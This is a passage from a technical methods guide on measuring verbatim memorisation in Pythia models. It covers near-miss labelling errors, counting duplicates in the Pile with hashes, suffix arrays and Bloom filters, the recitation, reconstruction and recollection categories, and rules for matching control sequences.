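If tokens are independent, a per-token accuracy of 0.98 gives all 32 right about 52% of the time, and 0.90 gives about 3%.

Suppose the model's accuracy is 0.98 per token on each of 1,000 sequences. About 524 would be listed as memorised, and the other 476 would be available as controls. Of those controls, about 342 would have one wrong token and 108 would have two. The model's per-token accuracy is the same on the listed sequences and the controls, so a study would be comparing groups separated only by chance.

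In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues describe a passage that counts as non-memorised for Pythia 12B under the strict rule. Given a 50-token prefix, the model reproduced the first 36 tokens of the continuation with greedy decoding. The correct 37th token was only its second choice, and the output diverged from the true text after that error. If the model had been given the correct 37th token, it would have completed the passage, because every remaining token was its first choice.

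How common near misses are depends on how a study picks its controls. The independence assumption exaggerates the problem, because real sequences differ in how well the model predicts them. Biderman and colleagues found a large spike at a score of 1, although they had expected the scores to fall off roughly exponentially, as they would if the model had a constant chance of getting each further token right. The spike suggests that many memorised passages continue well past 32 tokens. Randomly chosen controls are also mostly far from the cut-off. Eichin and colleagues found that, early in training, Pythia 1B correctly predicted over 80% of the tokens in memorised sequences, almost double the figure for their controls.

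But near misses become more common when researchers match the controls to the memorised group. Unlisted sequences that are as predictable and as heavily duplicated as the listed ones are also the most likely to have 30 or 31 of the 32 tokens reproduced correctly. Matching should make the comparison fairer, but it can also fill the control group with text that the model has nearly memorised.

The effect on a localisation study is easy to work out. Suppose that some head scores $M$ on average for truly memorised text and $U$ for other text. If a fraction $f$ of the controls is really memorised and a fraction $g$ of the memorised group is not, then the difference between the group averages is

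$$(1-g)M + gU - \big(fM + (1-f)U\big) = (1 - f - g)(M - U)$$

With $f = 0.2$ and $g = 0.1$, the study would observe 70% of the real difference. Labelling errors of this kind can hide a memorisation component but cannot create one, since the result is zero whenever $M = U$. The formula assumes that the mislabelled sequences are typical of their true group. If they are mostly code, for example, they could also introduce a covariate difference.

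### Approximate matches and repeated sampling

Some near misses differ from the original only in trivial ways. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that stopped models from producing any exact run of words from the training set. The models still produced close copies, with changed punctuation, spelling errors or "&" in place of "and".

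They also repeated the extraction experiment of Carlini and colleagues with a looser criterion, counting an output as memorised if its BLEU score, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share, was above 0.75. In the most extreme case this doubled the number of memorised samples. They picked the threshold by looking at examples and warn that it probably both overcounts and undercounts. Overcounting is the less serious error when choosing controls, because a wrongly rejected candidate leaves over 140 million others, although it matters more if the rejected ones are all of one type.

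Hayes and colleagues replaced greedy decoding with random sampling, which can produce the true continuation even when one of its tokens is only the model's second choice. If the model produces the true continuation with probability $p_z$ in one attempt, the chance of producing it at least once in $n$ attempts is $1 - (1 - p_z)^n$. For the 12B example above, $p_z$ was 16.2%, so it would take about six attempts on average. $p_z$ is the product of the true tokens' probabilities, which a single pass through the model provides, so no sampling is needed to calculate it.

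They applied this to 10,000 Enron emails from the Pile, sampling each token from the model's 40 likeliest.

| Model | Extracted by greedy decoding | Extracted by sampling, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

The right-hand column allows unlimited attempts, so it includes emails that the model would produce only very rarely. This makes it too broad to define memorised text. It is more useful as a warning about controls, because up to 8% of the emails that fail the greedy test for the 2.8B model still have some chance of being generated word for word.

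To check that they were not just counting lucky guesses, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on emails the model had not seen. Even after a very large number of attempts, fewer than 1% of these emails had a 10% chance of appearing, compared with over 5% of the training emails. This is reassuring, but some of the difference may come from the type of email, since the unseen emails came from a spam-filtering dataset and the training emails from one company.

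### Listed sequences that fail a second test

In 2026, Eichin and colleagues sampled sequences from the public lists and reran the 32-token test. To their surprise, around 10–20% of the sequences failed, across model sizes. Only a small fraction of the tokens were wrong, so they suspect small numerical differences caused by hardware and software that didn't match the original set-up. They had loaded the models through a different library than Biderman and colleagues had used.

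Greedy decoding is sensitive to such differences when the top two tokens are almost tied. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, values between 8 and 16 are spaced 0.0625 apart, so two logits in that range can round to the same value even if one token is up to 6% more likely than the other. Eichin and colleagues used bfloat16 for the 6.9B model and a more precise 32-bit format for the smaller ones, so rounding in their own runs cannot be the whole explanation. The order in which a program adds numbers also affects the result slightly, as does the precision of the original test.

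Very few tokens have to change for this to happen. If each token has an independent probability $\varepsilon$ of changing, all 32 tokens stay the same with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{32}$. A failure rate of 10% requires $\varepsilon$ to be about 0.3% (one token in 300), and a rate of 20% requires about 0.7% (one in 140).

The explanation is plausible, but Eichin and colleagues did not test it by rerunning the original code. They also analysed only 64 memorised sequences per model, so the failure rate for the full lists is uncertain. The version of the list could also matter. The file history of *pythia-memorized-evals*, the EleutherAI dataset that holds the lists, shows a later addition, "deduped.1b.new", for the deduplicated 1B model. A study of that model should report which file it used.

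If rounding is the cause, it must work in both directions, so some unlisted sequences would pass a second test. Eichin and colleagues took their controls from unlisted sequences and do not report how many of these passed. The number is probably small for random controls and larger for closely matched ones, which are more often just one token short.

Eichin and colleagues conclude that strict 32-token extraction may not be a robust definition of verbatim memorisation. The model still predicts nearly all the tokens in the sequences that failed, so they are very different from typical controls. The label is unreliable at the boundary between 31 and 32 correct tokens.

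### Measures that disagree about what is memorised first

Even a perfectly reproducible extraction test would measure only one kind of memorisation. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das et al., 2025) compares three measures during the same training runs. Under the recollection-based measure, which loosely resembles the extraction test, a string is memorised when its loss falls below a fixed value. The counterfactual measure requires the loss to be lower than it would be for a model trained without the string. The paper's own contextual measure is stricter, requiring the loss to fall below the lowest value that the model trained without the string ever reaches.

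They trained Mistral-7B, an open language model, on an artificial language with a known grammar and tracked three strings of different frequency. By the recollection-based measure, the most frequent string was memorised first, at epoch 6 (an epoch is one pass over the training data), and the others at epochs 10 and 12. The counterfactual and contextual measures reversed this order. A frequent string shares more of its grammar with the rest of the data, so a model can predict it fairly well without having seen it, and its loss must fall further before it counts as memorised under these measures. The reversal did not occur in every artificial language they tried, but the measures also gave different starting points for memorisation in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Bengali text.

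A rare, hard passage can therefore be missing from Pythia's lists of memorised sequences even though training on it greatly improved the model's predictions. If it is used as a control, the model cannot reproduce it verbatim, but training on it still changed the weights.

The opposite error affects the memorised group. Ghosh and colleagues took 10,000 sequences from the list for the deduplicated 1B model and tested OLMo-1B on them, which was trained on a different corpus. For 52% of the sequences, OLMo-1B predicted at least 90% of the tokens correctly, and for 39% it did at least as well as Pythia. They conclude that such sequences are predictable from context and not specifically memorised. This holds for their examples of counting sequences and repeated phrases, but is less convincing for two of their other examples, a passage from the Book of Acts and a software licence. Both texts are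 common on the web, so OLMo-1B may have memorised them too.

### A rule for labelling controls

There are three main ways to make the control label more reliable. Leaving a gap between the groups removes near misses and makes rounding errors mostly irrelevant, but, as in the GPT-Neo study, the controls tend to be harder to predict. A graded score, such as the number of correct tokens or $p_z$, uses every sequence and needs no cut-off, but it rises with predictability as well as with memorisation. The logarithm of $p_z$ is the negative of the total loss, so a study that uses it to measure memorisation cannot also match the groups on loss. Of the three, only testing several prefixes can find text the model reproduces from a different starting point, but it takes more computation, and each additional attempt gives predictable text another chance to pass by luck.

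A gap and a few extra prefixes work well together:

1. Take candidates from the first 64 tokens of training sequences that are not on the list for the exact model under study.
2. Run the listed sequences and the candidates through the same code at the same numerical precision. Drop any listed sequence that the model does not reproduce.
3. Give the model the true text and count how many of the last 32 tokens are its first choice at their position. Accept a candidate with 24 or fewer, and set aside those with 25 to 32 as a separate near-miss group.
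4. Reject a candidate if the model reproduces tokens 33 to 64 from only the 16 tokens before them, or tokens 65 to 96 from the first 64. Also reject it if the greedy output has a BLEU score above 0.75 against the true continuation.
5. Repeat the main analysis with a cut-off of 28 instead of 24, and report both results.

Step 3 counts first choices instead of using the original score so that one early error doesn't affect the rest of the count. Both methods identify the same sequences as fully memorised, because greedy decoding reproduces all 32 tokens if and only if each one is the model's first choice given the true text before it.

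The cut-off of 24 is a convention. If tokens were independent, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.90 on a sequence would have about a 1% chance of predicting 24 or fewer of the 32 tokens correctly, so very few sequences it knows well would be used as controls. The cut-off also makes predictable controls scarce. If too few remain to match the memorised group, it is better to raise the cut-off to 28 than to accept a poor match, and to use the near-miss group as a check. A component that really responds to memorisation should score higher on near misses than on controls that are equally predictable but further from the cut-off.

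## Counting how often a sequence occurs in the Pile

A sequence's duplication count depends on the search method and on what qualifies as a copy. A Bible verse with an unusual numbering style can have an exact-match count of 1 even though the model was trained on the same words many times in other formats. Such errors matter most at low counts, where most randomly chosen controls fall.

### The rolling hash behind the Pythia counts

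Prashanth and colleagues counted copies of 32-token strings. To avoid comparing every string with every other, they reduced each one to a single number, its hash. If the tokens have the ID numbers $c_1$ to $c_{32}$, the hash is

$$H = \left(c_1 + c_2 P + c_3 P^2 + \dots + c_{32} P^{31}\right) \bmod M$$

where $P = 60013$ and $M = 10^{18} + 3$ are both prime, and "mod $M$" means the remainder after division by $M$. Identical strings always have the same hash, and different strings almost never do. The hash is "rolling" because a program can update it when the window moves along by one token, instead of starting again:

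$$H_{\text{new}} = \left(P^{-1}(H_{\text{old}} - c_1) + c_{33} P^{31}\right) \bmod M$$

Here $P^{-1}$ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by $P$, modulo $M$. The count then takes three steps:

1. Hash the continuation (tokens 33 to 64) of every sequence under study.
2. Slide a 32-token window over every 2,049-token training sequence, and keep the location of each window whose hash equals that of a continuation.
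3. Compare the actual tokens at those locations, and count the exact matches.

The method counts occurrences of the continuation alone. Suppose a blog post ends with a unique sentence, followed by a sign-up form that 5,000 other pages also use. If the form fills tokens 33 to 64, the sequence has a count of about 5,000, even though its prefix occurs once. The method also skips copies that cross the boundary between two training sequences (about 1.5% of window positions), but this doesn't matter, because no training sequence contains those copies whole.

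It is less clear whether the counts refer to the corpus or to the training run. The paper describes the windows as coming from sequences seen during training. Training covered about one and a half passes for the deduplicated models, so if the counts refer to the training run, a passage from the repeated part would have a count of 2 even if the corpus contained it once. Seven of the eight rarely copied code examples printed in the paper have a count of exactly 2. Eight examples are too few to settle the question, and memorised text would tend to have more than one copy anyway. But a factor of two matters in this study because its cut-off for "highly duplicated" is only six copies.

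### Suffix arrays and infini-gram

A suffix array makes it possible to count strings of any length. It lists every position in the corpus, in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For "to be or not to be", with the words numbered from 0, the list is:

| Position | Text from that position |
|---|---|
| 5 | be |
| 1 | be or not to be |
| 3 | not to be |
| 2 | or not to be |
| 4 | to be |
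| 0 | to be or not to be |

The two positions where "to be" starts are next to each other in the sorted list, as are all copies of any other string. A program can therefore count a string by finding its first and last entries, repeatedly halving the range it searches. In a corpus of 360 billion tokens, finding each entry takes about 39 halvings.

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built such an index for the Pile. Counting a string took 13 or 14 milliseconds, whether it was 2 tokens long or 1,000. The index takes up 7 bytes per token, or about 2.5 TB for the Pile. It also gives the location of every copy, so a researcher can read each one in context and check which document it comes from.

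The work of building an index is no longer a good reason to avoid exact counts. In *Cascade*, Khan and Pandey (2026) indexed the deduplicated Pile in 37 minutes on one server with a single GPU. Infini-gram's own software took 134 minutes on the same machine, and the two search engines gave identical counts on every batch of test queries.

### Bloom filters

*Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) describes a much smaller tool that shows only whether a text is in the Pile. The tool uses a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a string, the program runs it through several hash functions and sets the bits at the resulting positions to 1. To look up a string, it computes the string's positions in the same way and checks those bits. If any bit is 0, the filter does not contain the string. If all are 1, it probably does, although other strings may have set those bits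 by chance.

They standardised the white space in the Pile, cut the text into consecutive 50-character tiles and stored only those tiles in a filter. The filter takes up 27 GB, about 3% of the size of the corpus. A search checks every 50-character stretch of the query against it. The search will always detect a copied passage of at least 99 characters, because the passage must contain a complete tile, but a shorter passage may not contain one. Carlini and colleagues reported an average of 127 characters per 50 tokens, which gives a 32-token continuation about 81 characters. It would contain a complete tile in only 32 of the 50 possible alignments, so the filter would miss a single copy 36% of the time. A full 64-token window, at about 163 characters, is long enough to avoid this problem.

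On newspaper text written after the Pile, Marone and Van Durme measured a false-match rate of 0.07% per lookup. A 163-character query needs 114 lookups, so it has about an 8% chance of at least one false match. In their test, however, false matches never formed a longer chain, so a chain of matching tiles is good evidence of a real copy.

The filter's main drawback for choosing controls is that it does not count occurrences. Every sequence from the Pile produces a match, so a passage that occurs once gives the same result as one that occurs 10,000 times. The filter is better suited to confirming that new text is absent from the Pile, and Huang and colleagues used it for this before injecting their own sequences into training.

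### Counting in a sample

Huang and colleagues considered a full index too resource-intensive, so they searched a sample to count occurrences. They took 2,500 memorised and 2,500 non-memorised sequences, cut a 16-token piece from each, and looked for these pieces in 10.24 million of the roughly 98 million training sequences in the deduplicated Pile.

The sample contains a fraction $q \approx 0.104$ of the corpus. If a string has $c$ copies in different sequences, the sample should contain $cq$ of them on average, and the chance that the sample contains none is $(1-q)^c$.

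| Copies in the corpus | Expected in the sample | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.52 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 20 | 2.1 | 11% |
| 50 | 5.2 | 0.4% |

Scaling up the count does not help with rare sequences, because each copy found stands for about 9.6 in the corpus, so the only possible estimates are 0, 10, 19, 29 and so on. For a sequence with 100 copies in the corpus, the estimate has a standard error of about 29%, which is good enough for sorting sequences into broad bands. Huang and colleagues needed little more precision than that, because they used the counts mainly to choose how often to repeat their injected text.

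Matching memorised and control sequences on counts from a sample can leave the groups with different true counts. In an invented example, every sequence has either 1 copy or 10, and 80% of the memorised sequences have 10 copies, compared with 20% of the controls. A researcher who sees only the sample keeps the sequences with a sample count of zero, so the two groups match perfectly on the measured count.

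| Average true copies | Memorised | Controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before matching | 8.2 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| After matching on a sample count of 0 | 6.4 | 1.8 | 4.6 |

Matching on sample counts removes only about 15% of the difference between the memorised and control sequences. A memorised sequence with no copies in the sample usually occurs 10 times in the Pile and was missed by the sample, whereas a control with no copies in the sample is usually rare in the Pile too. A balance table based on the sample counts would still show no difference between the groups.

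The 16-token pieces introduce another imbalance. For memorised sequences, Huang and colleagues cut the piece from the part that the model reproduced, which is likely to be the most copied part. For other sequences, they cut it from anywhere.

### Why the deduplicated Pile still repeats itself

Counting is still necessary with the deduplicated Pile. Deduplication removed near-duplicate documents, but a passage can occur thousands of times in documents that are otherwise different.

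MinHash is the standard method for finding near-duplicate documents. It breaks each document into short overlapping pieces, called shingles, and measures the similarity of two documents by their Jaccard index $J$, the number of shingles they share divided by the number that occur in either. Calculating $J$ for every pair would take too long for a large corpus. Gao and colleagues estimated that comparing every pair of documents in the Pile would take several hundred thousand years, even with MinHash.

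MinHash replaces each document with a short signature. A hash function gives every shingle a number, and the program keeps the smallest. Any shingle in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the two minimums agree only if that shingle is in both. They therefore agree with probability $J$. Repeating this with many hash functions gives an estimate of $J$ from the share of agreements. To avoid comparing all pairs, *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which describes a recent multilingual corpus, divides 112 hashes into 14 bands of 8 and compares only documents that agree on at least one whole band. The chance of this is

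$$1 - (1 - J^8)^{14}$$

which is 92% for documents with $J = 0.8$ but only 5% for those with $J = 0.5$. The method then treats pairs with an estimated similarity above 0.8 as near-duplicates.

This removes near-duplicate documents but not repeated passages. If two documents of equal length share a fraction $s$ of their shingles, then $J = s/(2-s)$, so they must share 89% of their shingles to reach $J = 0.8$. If the same licence makes up 15% of each of 10,000 otherwise different source files, any two of the files have a similarity of only 0.08, so all 10,000 copies of the licence remain.

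The standard Pile was deduplicated even less. Gao and colleagues ran MinHash only within the two web components most likely to contain duplicates, where 28% and 26% of documents were duplicates. They did not have enough memory to compare documents across components, so a text could remain in both the web crawl and the collection of court opinions, for example. For the deduplicated Pile, *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) also describes a near-duplicate filter based on MinHash.

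Khan and Pandey's index shows that at about 21% of positions in the deduplicated Pile, the next 16 tokens also occur elsewhere in it. The longest repeated stretch is 2.2 million tokens. Removing such repeats requires comparing passages rather than whole documents. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) does this by scanning a suffix array for neighbouring entries that share at least 50 tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a more recent open model, used a suffix-array stage after MinHash specifically to remove repeated boilerplate.

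### Copies with small changes

The exact methods all miss passages that differ by even one token, so Prashanth and colleagues added two looser measures. They first converted each 64-token sequence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted how many other sequences had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Among these semantic matches, they looked for sequences whose prefixes had a low edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another.

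The semantic count includes text that is not a copy in any useful sense, since two news reports of the same football match could pass the cosine test without sharing a phrase. Edit distance is much closer to what a duplication count should measure, and an extra space counts as only one edit. But Prashanth and colleagues applied it only to sequences that had passed the cosine test, and they compared only the prefixes, whereas their exact count uses only the continuation.

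Near-copies matter because models learn from them. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on books into which they had inserted ten versions of each 100-token sequence, the original and nine with some tokens replaced. They then tested how well the model's loss distinguished the original sequences from similar unseen ones (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The score was 0.90 with ten exact copies and 0.59 with a single copy. It was still 0.87 when each of the nine altered versions had 4 tokens replaced, and 0.68 when each had 32 replaced. The test detects much weaker memorisation than verbatim recitation requires, so near-copies may contribute less to 32-token extraction than these scores suggest.

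An exact count would miss most of these near-copies. If 4 of 100 tokens change at random, a given 32-token window has only a 21% chance of containing none of the changes. Shilov and colleagues also searched the Pile and found that almost 30% of duplicated sequences have at least one other copy that differs by no more than 4 tokens. For 10% of them, there were as many near-copies as exact ones, so an exact count found only half of the copies. They describe this as a major confounder for studies that rely on naturally occurring duplicates.

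### Memorised text that seemed to occur only once or twice

In the sample count by Huang and colleagues, 94% of the sequences that Pythia 6.9B had memorised occurred at least once per 5 million training sequences, or about 20 times in the deduplicated Pile. They read the other 6% (about 150 sequences) to find out how the model could have memorised something so rare, and found that all of them fell into four types.

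| Type | Share | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | A standard pattern whose variable part is usually in the prompt | Java code that reads and sets a named value |
| Variation | 21% | Common text with different spacing, punctuation or wording | A psalm with verse numbers in the text |
| Induction | 17% | A number sequence or repetition that the prompt has already started | Rows of consecutive numbers |
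| Composition | 8% | Frequent parts combined by a rule that the prompt makes clear | Drug names followed by their abbreviations |

Infini-gram finds only one or two occurrences of each of the paper's printed examples, so sampling error does not explain them. Sampling error may explain some of the others, since a string with exactly 20 copies has a 37% chance of appearing no more than once in the sample. For the sequences that were not undercounted, Huang and colleagues found that a checkpoint saved before the sequence appeared in training could already produce it, or something very close, so the model had not memorised it from that one occurrence.

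Better counting would help mainly with the variations, which are copies that exact search misses. The remaining 79% may really be rare as strings of tokens, but they are easy to predict, and a study has to measure predictability separately.

Matching on exact counts alone can therefore produce a badly unbalanced comparison. If a researcher pairs memorised sequences that have a count of 1 with controls that have the same count, the memorised side would, judging by the hand check, consist almost entirely of templates, number sequences and lightly edited common text. The control side would be a cross-section of rare text, much of it ordinary prose. An attention head that continues number sequences could then be mistaken for a memorisation head. Individual controls can also be misclassified. For example, an oddly formatted Bible verse that the model fails to reproduce exactly would be treated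 as text the model saw once.

Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, may have run into this problem. Arnold sorted Pile sequences into bands of 1 to 9, 10 to 99 and 100 to 999 exact copies, and compared how often GPT-Neo models memorised simple and complex text within each band. Complexity was measured by intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a text's token embeddings vary. In the lowest band, the models memorised simple text more often. But Arnold's example of simple text is a passage from a website privacy policy, while the complex example describes a small town on a lake. Privacy policies exist in countless slightly different versions, so at the same exact count, the training data probably contained much more text like the first passage than like the second. Arnold acknowledges leaving out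 near-duplicates, but gives this as a reason the study may underestimate memorisation.

### Corpus version, window length and tokenisation

A count should come from the corpus that the model trained on. For the standard Pythia models, this is the full Pile with its deliberate repeats. For the deduplicated models, it is the deduplicated Pile, with text in the repeated half-pass counted twice. Indexes may also leave out documents. For their own experiments, Liu and colleagues removed documents that overlapped with the Pile's test data. These were 0.6% of the total but 5.3% of the GitHub files, so counts from that index would be slightly low for code.

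Infini-gram can return a count of zero for text that the model did see if the text spans two documents, because Pythia's training sequences run documents together with no marker between them, whereas infini-gram inserts a separator. The Pile has about 211 million documents, averaging roughly 1,600 tokens each, so about 4% of 64-token windows contain a boundary. The simplest solution is to exclude these windows from both groups.

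As for window length, a longer string can never have more copies than a shorter one inside it. Counting the 32-token continuation keeps a study comparable with the existing Pythia counts, but the prefix and the full 64 tokens are worth counting too. Together they show how often the prefix leads to this particular continuation:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{count}(\text{prefix} + \text{continuation})}{\text{count}(\text{prefix})}$$

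Two passages could each have 10 full copies in the Pile. If the first passage's prefix also occurs 10 times, the same continuation follows it 100% of the time, so the model has only one continuation to learn. If the second passage's prefix occurs 1,000 times, its continuation follows only 1% of the time, and greedy decoding will probably produce something else. The first passage would then count as memorised and the second would become a control, even though their duplication counts are identical.

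The index should also use the model's own tokeniser. The deduplicated Pile has 207 billion tokens in Pythia's tokenisation but 238 billion in Llama 2's, which Khan and Pandey used, so a fixed number of tokens covers less text in their index. The ends of the window are a bigger problem. If a 64-token window starts in the middle of a word, a different tokeniser may split the fragment in a way that never occurs in the corpus, and the search returns zero. Liu and colleagues built a separate index for GPT-Neo's tokeniser, and Pythia needs its own. If only a Llama 2 index is available, trimming the query to whole words avoids the worst errors.

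Some memorised sequences could also look rare because the same string was tokenised differently elsewhere in the Pile. Prashanth and colleagues checked this and found that rare sequences with more textual matches were no more likely to be memorised.

Searching directly for near-copies is becoming practical. Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, extended suffix arrays to find matches with substituted, inserted or deleted words, judging similarity by word meaning. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches finished within 0.28 seconds. But they did not index the Pile, and they designed the method for short queries, so researchers would have to split a 64-token window.

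An ordinary exact search also finds more near-copies if the window is split. If near-copies have 4 random changes per 100 tokens, searching for a whole 32-token continuation finds 21% of them. Searching for its two 16-token halves separately, and counting a location if either half matches, finds 78%. Shorter pieces match more stock phrases by coincidence, so reading a few dozen matches is worthwhile before using the count to choose controls.

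## Recitation, reconstruction and recollection: what predicts memorisation in Pythia

Duplication count is only one of the properties that separate memorised text from the rest of the Pile. Prashanth and colleagues measured more than a dozen for the deduplicated Pythia models, so their study is the best available guide to what a control group should match. They studied which sequences a model memorises, not its internals, and concluded that memorised text comes in three kinds, each with its own predictors.

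### The two samples and their properties

The memorised sample is EleutherAI's full list for each deduplicated model. The researchers left out the 160M model because its list behaved oddly and they could not rule out a bug. The comparison sample is a random 3% of the Pile, or more than four million sequences, each cut to its first 64 tokens. This sample represents the whole corpus, so the 12B model has memorised a little over 1% of its sequences.

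| Property | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Copies | Exact occurrences of the continuation, found with a rolling hash |
| Looser matches | Sequences with a similar meaning, and those among them with a similar prefix |
| Token frequency | Mean, median, quartiles, minimum and maximum of the tokens' counts in the Pile |
| Templates | Whether the text repeats itself or counts upwards |
| Compressibility | Length after Huffman coding |
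| Perplexity | Of the prefix, the continuation and the two together |

Huffman coding gives common symbols short binary codes and rare symbols long ones, so repetitive text takes fewer bits to encode. For example, a sequence of 32 symbols takes 32 bits if it contains only two distinct symbols and 160 bits if all 32 are different.

Memorised and non-memorised sequences differ in their typical number of copies and perplexity, but for some other properties the main difference is that the memorised values are more concentrated. Comparing only the averages would miss this, so a balance check should also compare the spread.

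### Three kinds of memorised text

Prashanth and colleagues sort sequences by two rules. A sequence with at least six copies is a candidate for recitation. One that follows a template is a candidate for reconstruction, and the rest are candidates for recollection. The rules apply to any sequence, memorised or not, so a researcher can sort controls the same way.

| Category | Memorised example | Copies |
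|---|---|---|
| Recitation | The address of HarperCollins's New Zealand office | 2,303 |
| Reconstruction | The numbers from 181 to 202 in order | 2 |
| Recollection | A numbered list of factors in a child custody ruling | 2 |

When a sequence meets both rules, the number of copies seems to take precedence, since none of the reconstructed examples in the paper has more than four copies. The recitation group therefore includes templates that have many copies.

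The program that detects templates looks for text that "ticks over" at a fixed interval. To find incrementing templates, it works as follows:

1. Split the text at white space, convert hexadecimal and similar numbers to decimal, and separate digits from letters, so that "XMM3" becomes "XMM" and 3.
2. Reject the text if it contains fewer than three numbers.
3. Try each possible interval, up to half the number of items. For an interval of 5, compare items 1, 6, 11 and so on, then items 2, 7, 12, and continue until every item belongs to a series.
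4. Accept the interval if every series either stays the same or is an arithmetic progression, with at least one progression that changes. A series that mixes words and numbers fails.

One memorised example lists seasons of the Turkish Third Football League, each followed by the same heading. Taking every 11th item in the text gives 11 series. Two are year numbers that go up by one (1970, 1971, 1972 and 71, 72, 73), and the other nine never change. For purely repeating templates, the program splits the text into single characters and requires every series to stay the same.

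These rules are strict and miss many patterns that a reader would recognise immediately. The recollected examples include code that defines "mode_custom_5" and then "mode_custom_6" in the same way. The text starts partway through a line, which may be enough to break one of the series. Prashanth and colleagues acknowledge that recollected code is mostly templates that their rules do not cover. A rival scheme based on attention patterns has only two categories.

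Recollected prose may also be less rare than its copy count suggests. Much of it is legal or religious text, such as a passage from the Gospel of Luke, with verse numbers, that has four exact copies. According to the category counts, about 12.5% of the sequences the 6.9B model memorised were recollected, meaning they had at most five copies. Huang and colleagues estimated that only 6% of the same model's memorised sequences had fewer than about 20 copies. They counted 16-token pieces instead of 32-token continuations and excluded much repetitive text. The shorter pieces probably explain much of the gap. If so, many recollected passages are rare combinations of common phrases, and their controls should match them on 16-token counts too.

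### Larger models recollect more

The mix of categories changes with model size. The percentages below come from dividing the counts in the paper.

| Model | Recited | Reconstructed | Recollected | Recollected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 362,550 | 30,430 | 18,468 | 4.49% |
| 1B | 878,456 | 49,253 | 105,163 | 10.18% |
| 6.9B | 1,416,014 | 53,968 | 210,314 | 12.52% |
| 12B | 1,566,369 | 55,114 | 249,733 | 13.35% |

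Prashanth and colleagues give the recollected share for the 12B model as 11.34%, which does not match their own counts. The reconstructed share has a similar error (4.10% in the paper, 2.95% from the counts). They report a sudden rise in reconstruction during the last seventh of training and suggest that the model may have had a breakthrough with complex templates. The corrected figure shows no rise, since the reconstructed share was 3.01% before the last seventh of training and 2.95% at the end.

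The main finding still holds after the correction and is slightly stronger. From the smallest model to the largest, recollected sequences increase more than 13-fold, recited ones about fourfold and reconstructed ones less than twofold. The smallest model handles simple templates nearly as well as the largest.

A study that compares models of different sizes therefore also compares different mixtures of text. If a component seems more important for memorisation at 12B than at 70M, this may be because the 12B group contains three times the share of rare prose and code. Researchers can avoid this confound by choosing controls separately for each model and comparing sizes within one category at a time.

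### Why six copies?

The threshold comes from perplexity. For each number of copies, Prashanth and colleagues compared the perplexity distributions of memorised and non-memorised sequences in the 12B model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $P$ is the distribution for memorised text and $Q$ is the distribution for non-memorised text. The divergence was highest for sequences with six copies and close to zero for highly duplicated text, where the two distributions were nearly identical.

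The exact number matters less than the peak might suggest. Predictions of memorisation were generally no better with thresholds of one or ten copies, but the paper does not show a sudden change in how the model works at six copies. Eichin and colleagues later used the same split for their own groups. Applying it consistently requires a single method of counting, because a passage with three copies in the corpus may have six in the training run.

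The near-zero gap at the highest copy counts means that controls there are easy to match on perplexity. This is partly because many of them are near misses. Carlini and colleagues looked at passages that their 6-billion-parameter model had failed to memorise despite thousands of copies. Many of the model's completions were mostly correct and differed only in characters that did not affect the meaning. At around six copies, by contrast, a control as predictable as the memorised text is harder to find.

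### How closely to match on copies

To see which properties matter in each category, Prashanth and colleagues trained three logistic regressions, one per category. A logistic regression adds up the properties $x_k$ of a sequence, each multiplied by a weight $w_k$, to predict the log-odds of memorisation:

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_k w_k x_k$$

Additional copies made memorisation more likely among recollection candidates but hardly mattered among recitation candidates. The researchers conclude that exposure beyond five copies adds little.

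This conflicts with the finding of Carlini and colleagues that the memorised share keeps rising with the logarithm of the number of copies. The regression may have missed such a rise. The researchers rescaled each property to a standard deviation of 1 but do not mention taking logarithms. The recited examples range from 7 to 18,963 copies. If the standard deviation were 5,000 copies, going from 10 to 100 copies would raise the rescaled count by only 0.018. Even with a weight of 0.5, the odds of memorisation would rise by less than 1%. A small weight on the raw count is therefore consistent with a real effect for every tenfold increase.

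A matching rule can satisfy both studies:

| Copies of the memorised sequence | Acceptable control |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | The same number of copies |
| 6 or more | At least 6, and between half and twice as many |

One extra copy can double the exposure of a passage with few copies, but passages with 1,000 and 1,200 copies are close enough to match. After matching, the two groups should also have the same mean log copy count, because controls that always fall at the lower end of the allowed range would leave a consistent difference between the groups.

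### What the regressions could not predict

The three regressions together predicted memorisation more accurately than a single regression for all text. They also did better than three regressions based on the best split found by an automatic search, which divided text by compressibility and then by number of copies. The exception was recollection, where the regression had low precision, meaning that many of the sequences it predicted to be memorised were not.

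Some of this follows from how rare recollection is. Khan and Pandey's index shows that about four fifths of positions in the deduplicated Pile start a 16-token string that occurs only once, so most sequences must be recollection candidates. The 12B model memorised 249,733 of them, or roughly 0.2%. A classifier that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged only 5% of the rest would still have a precision under 4%.

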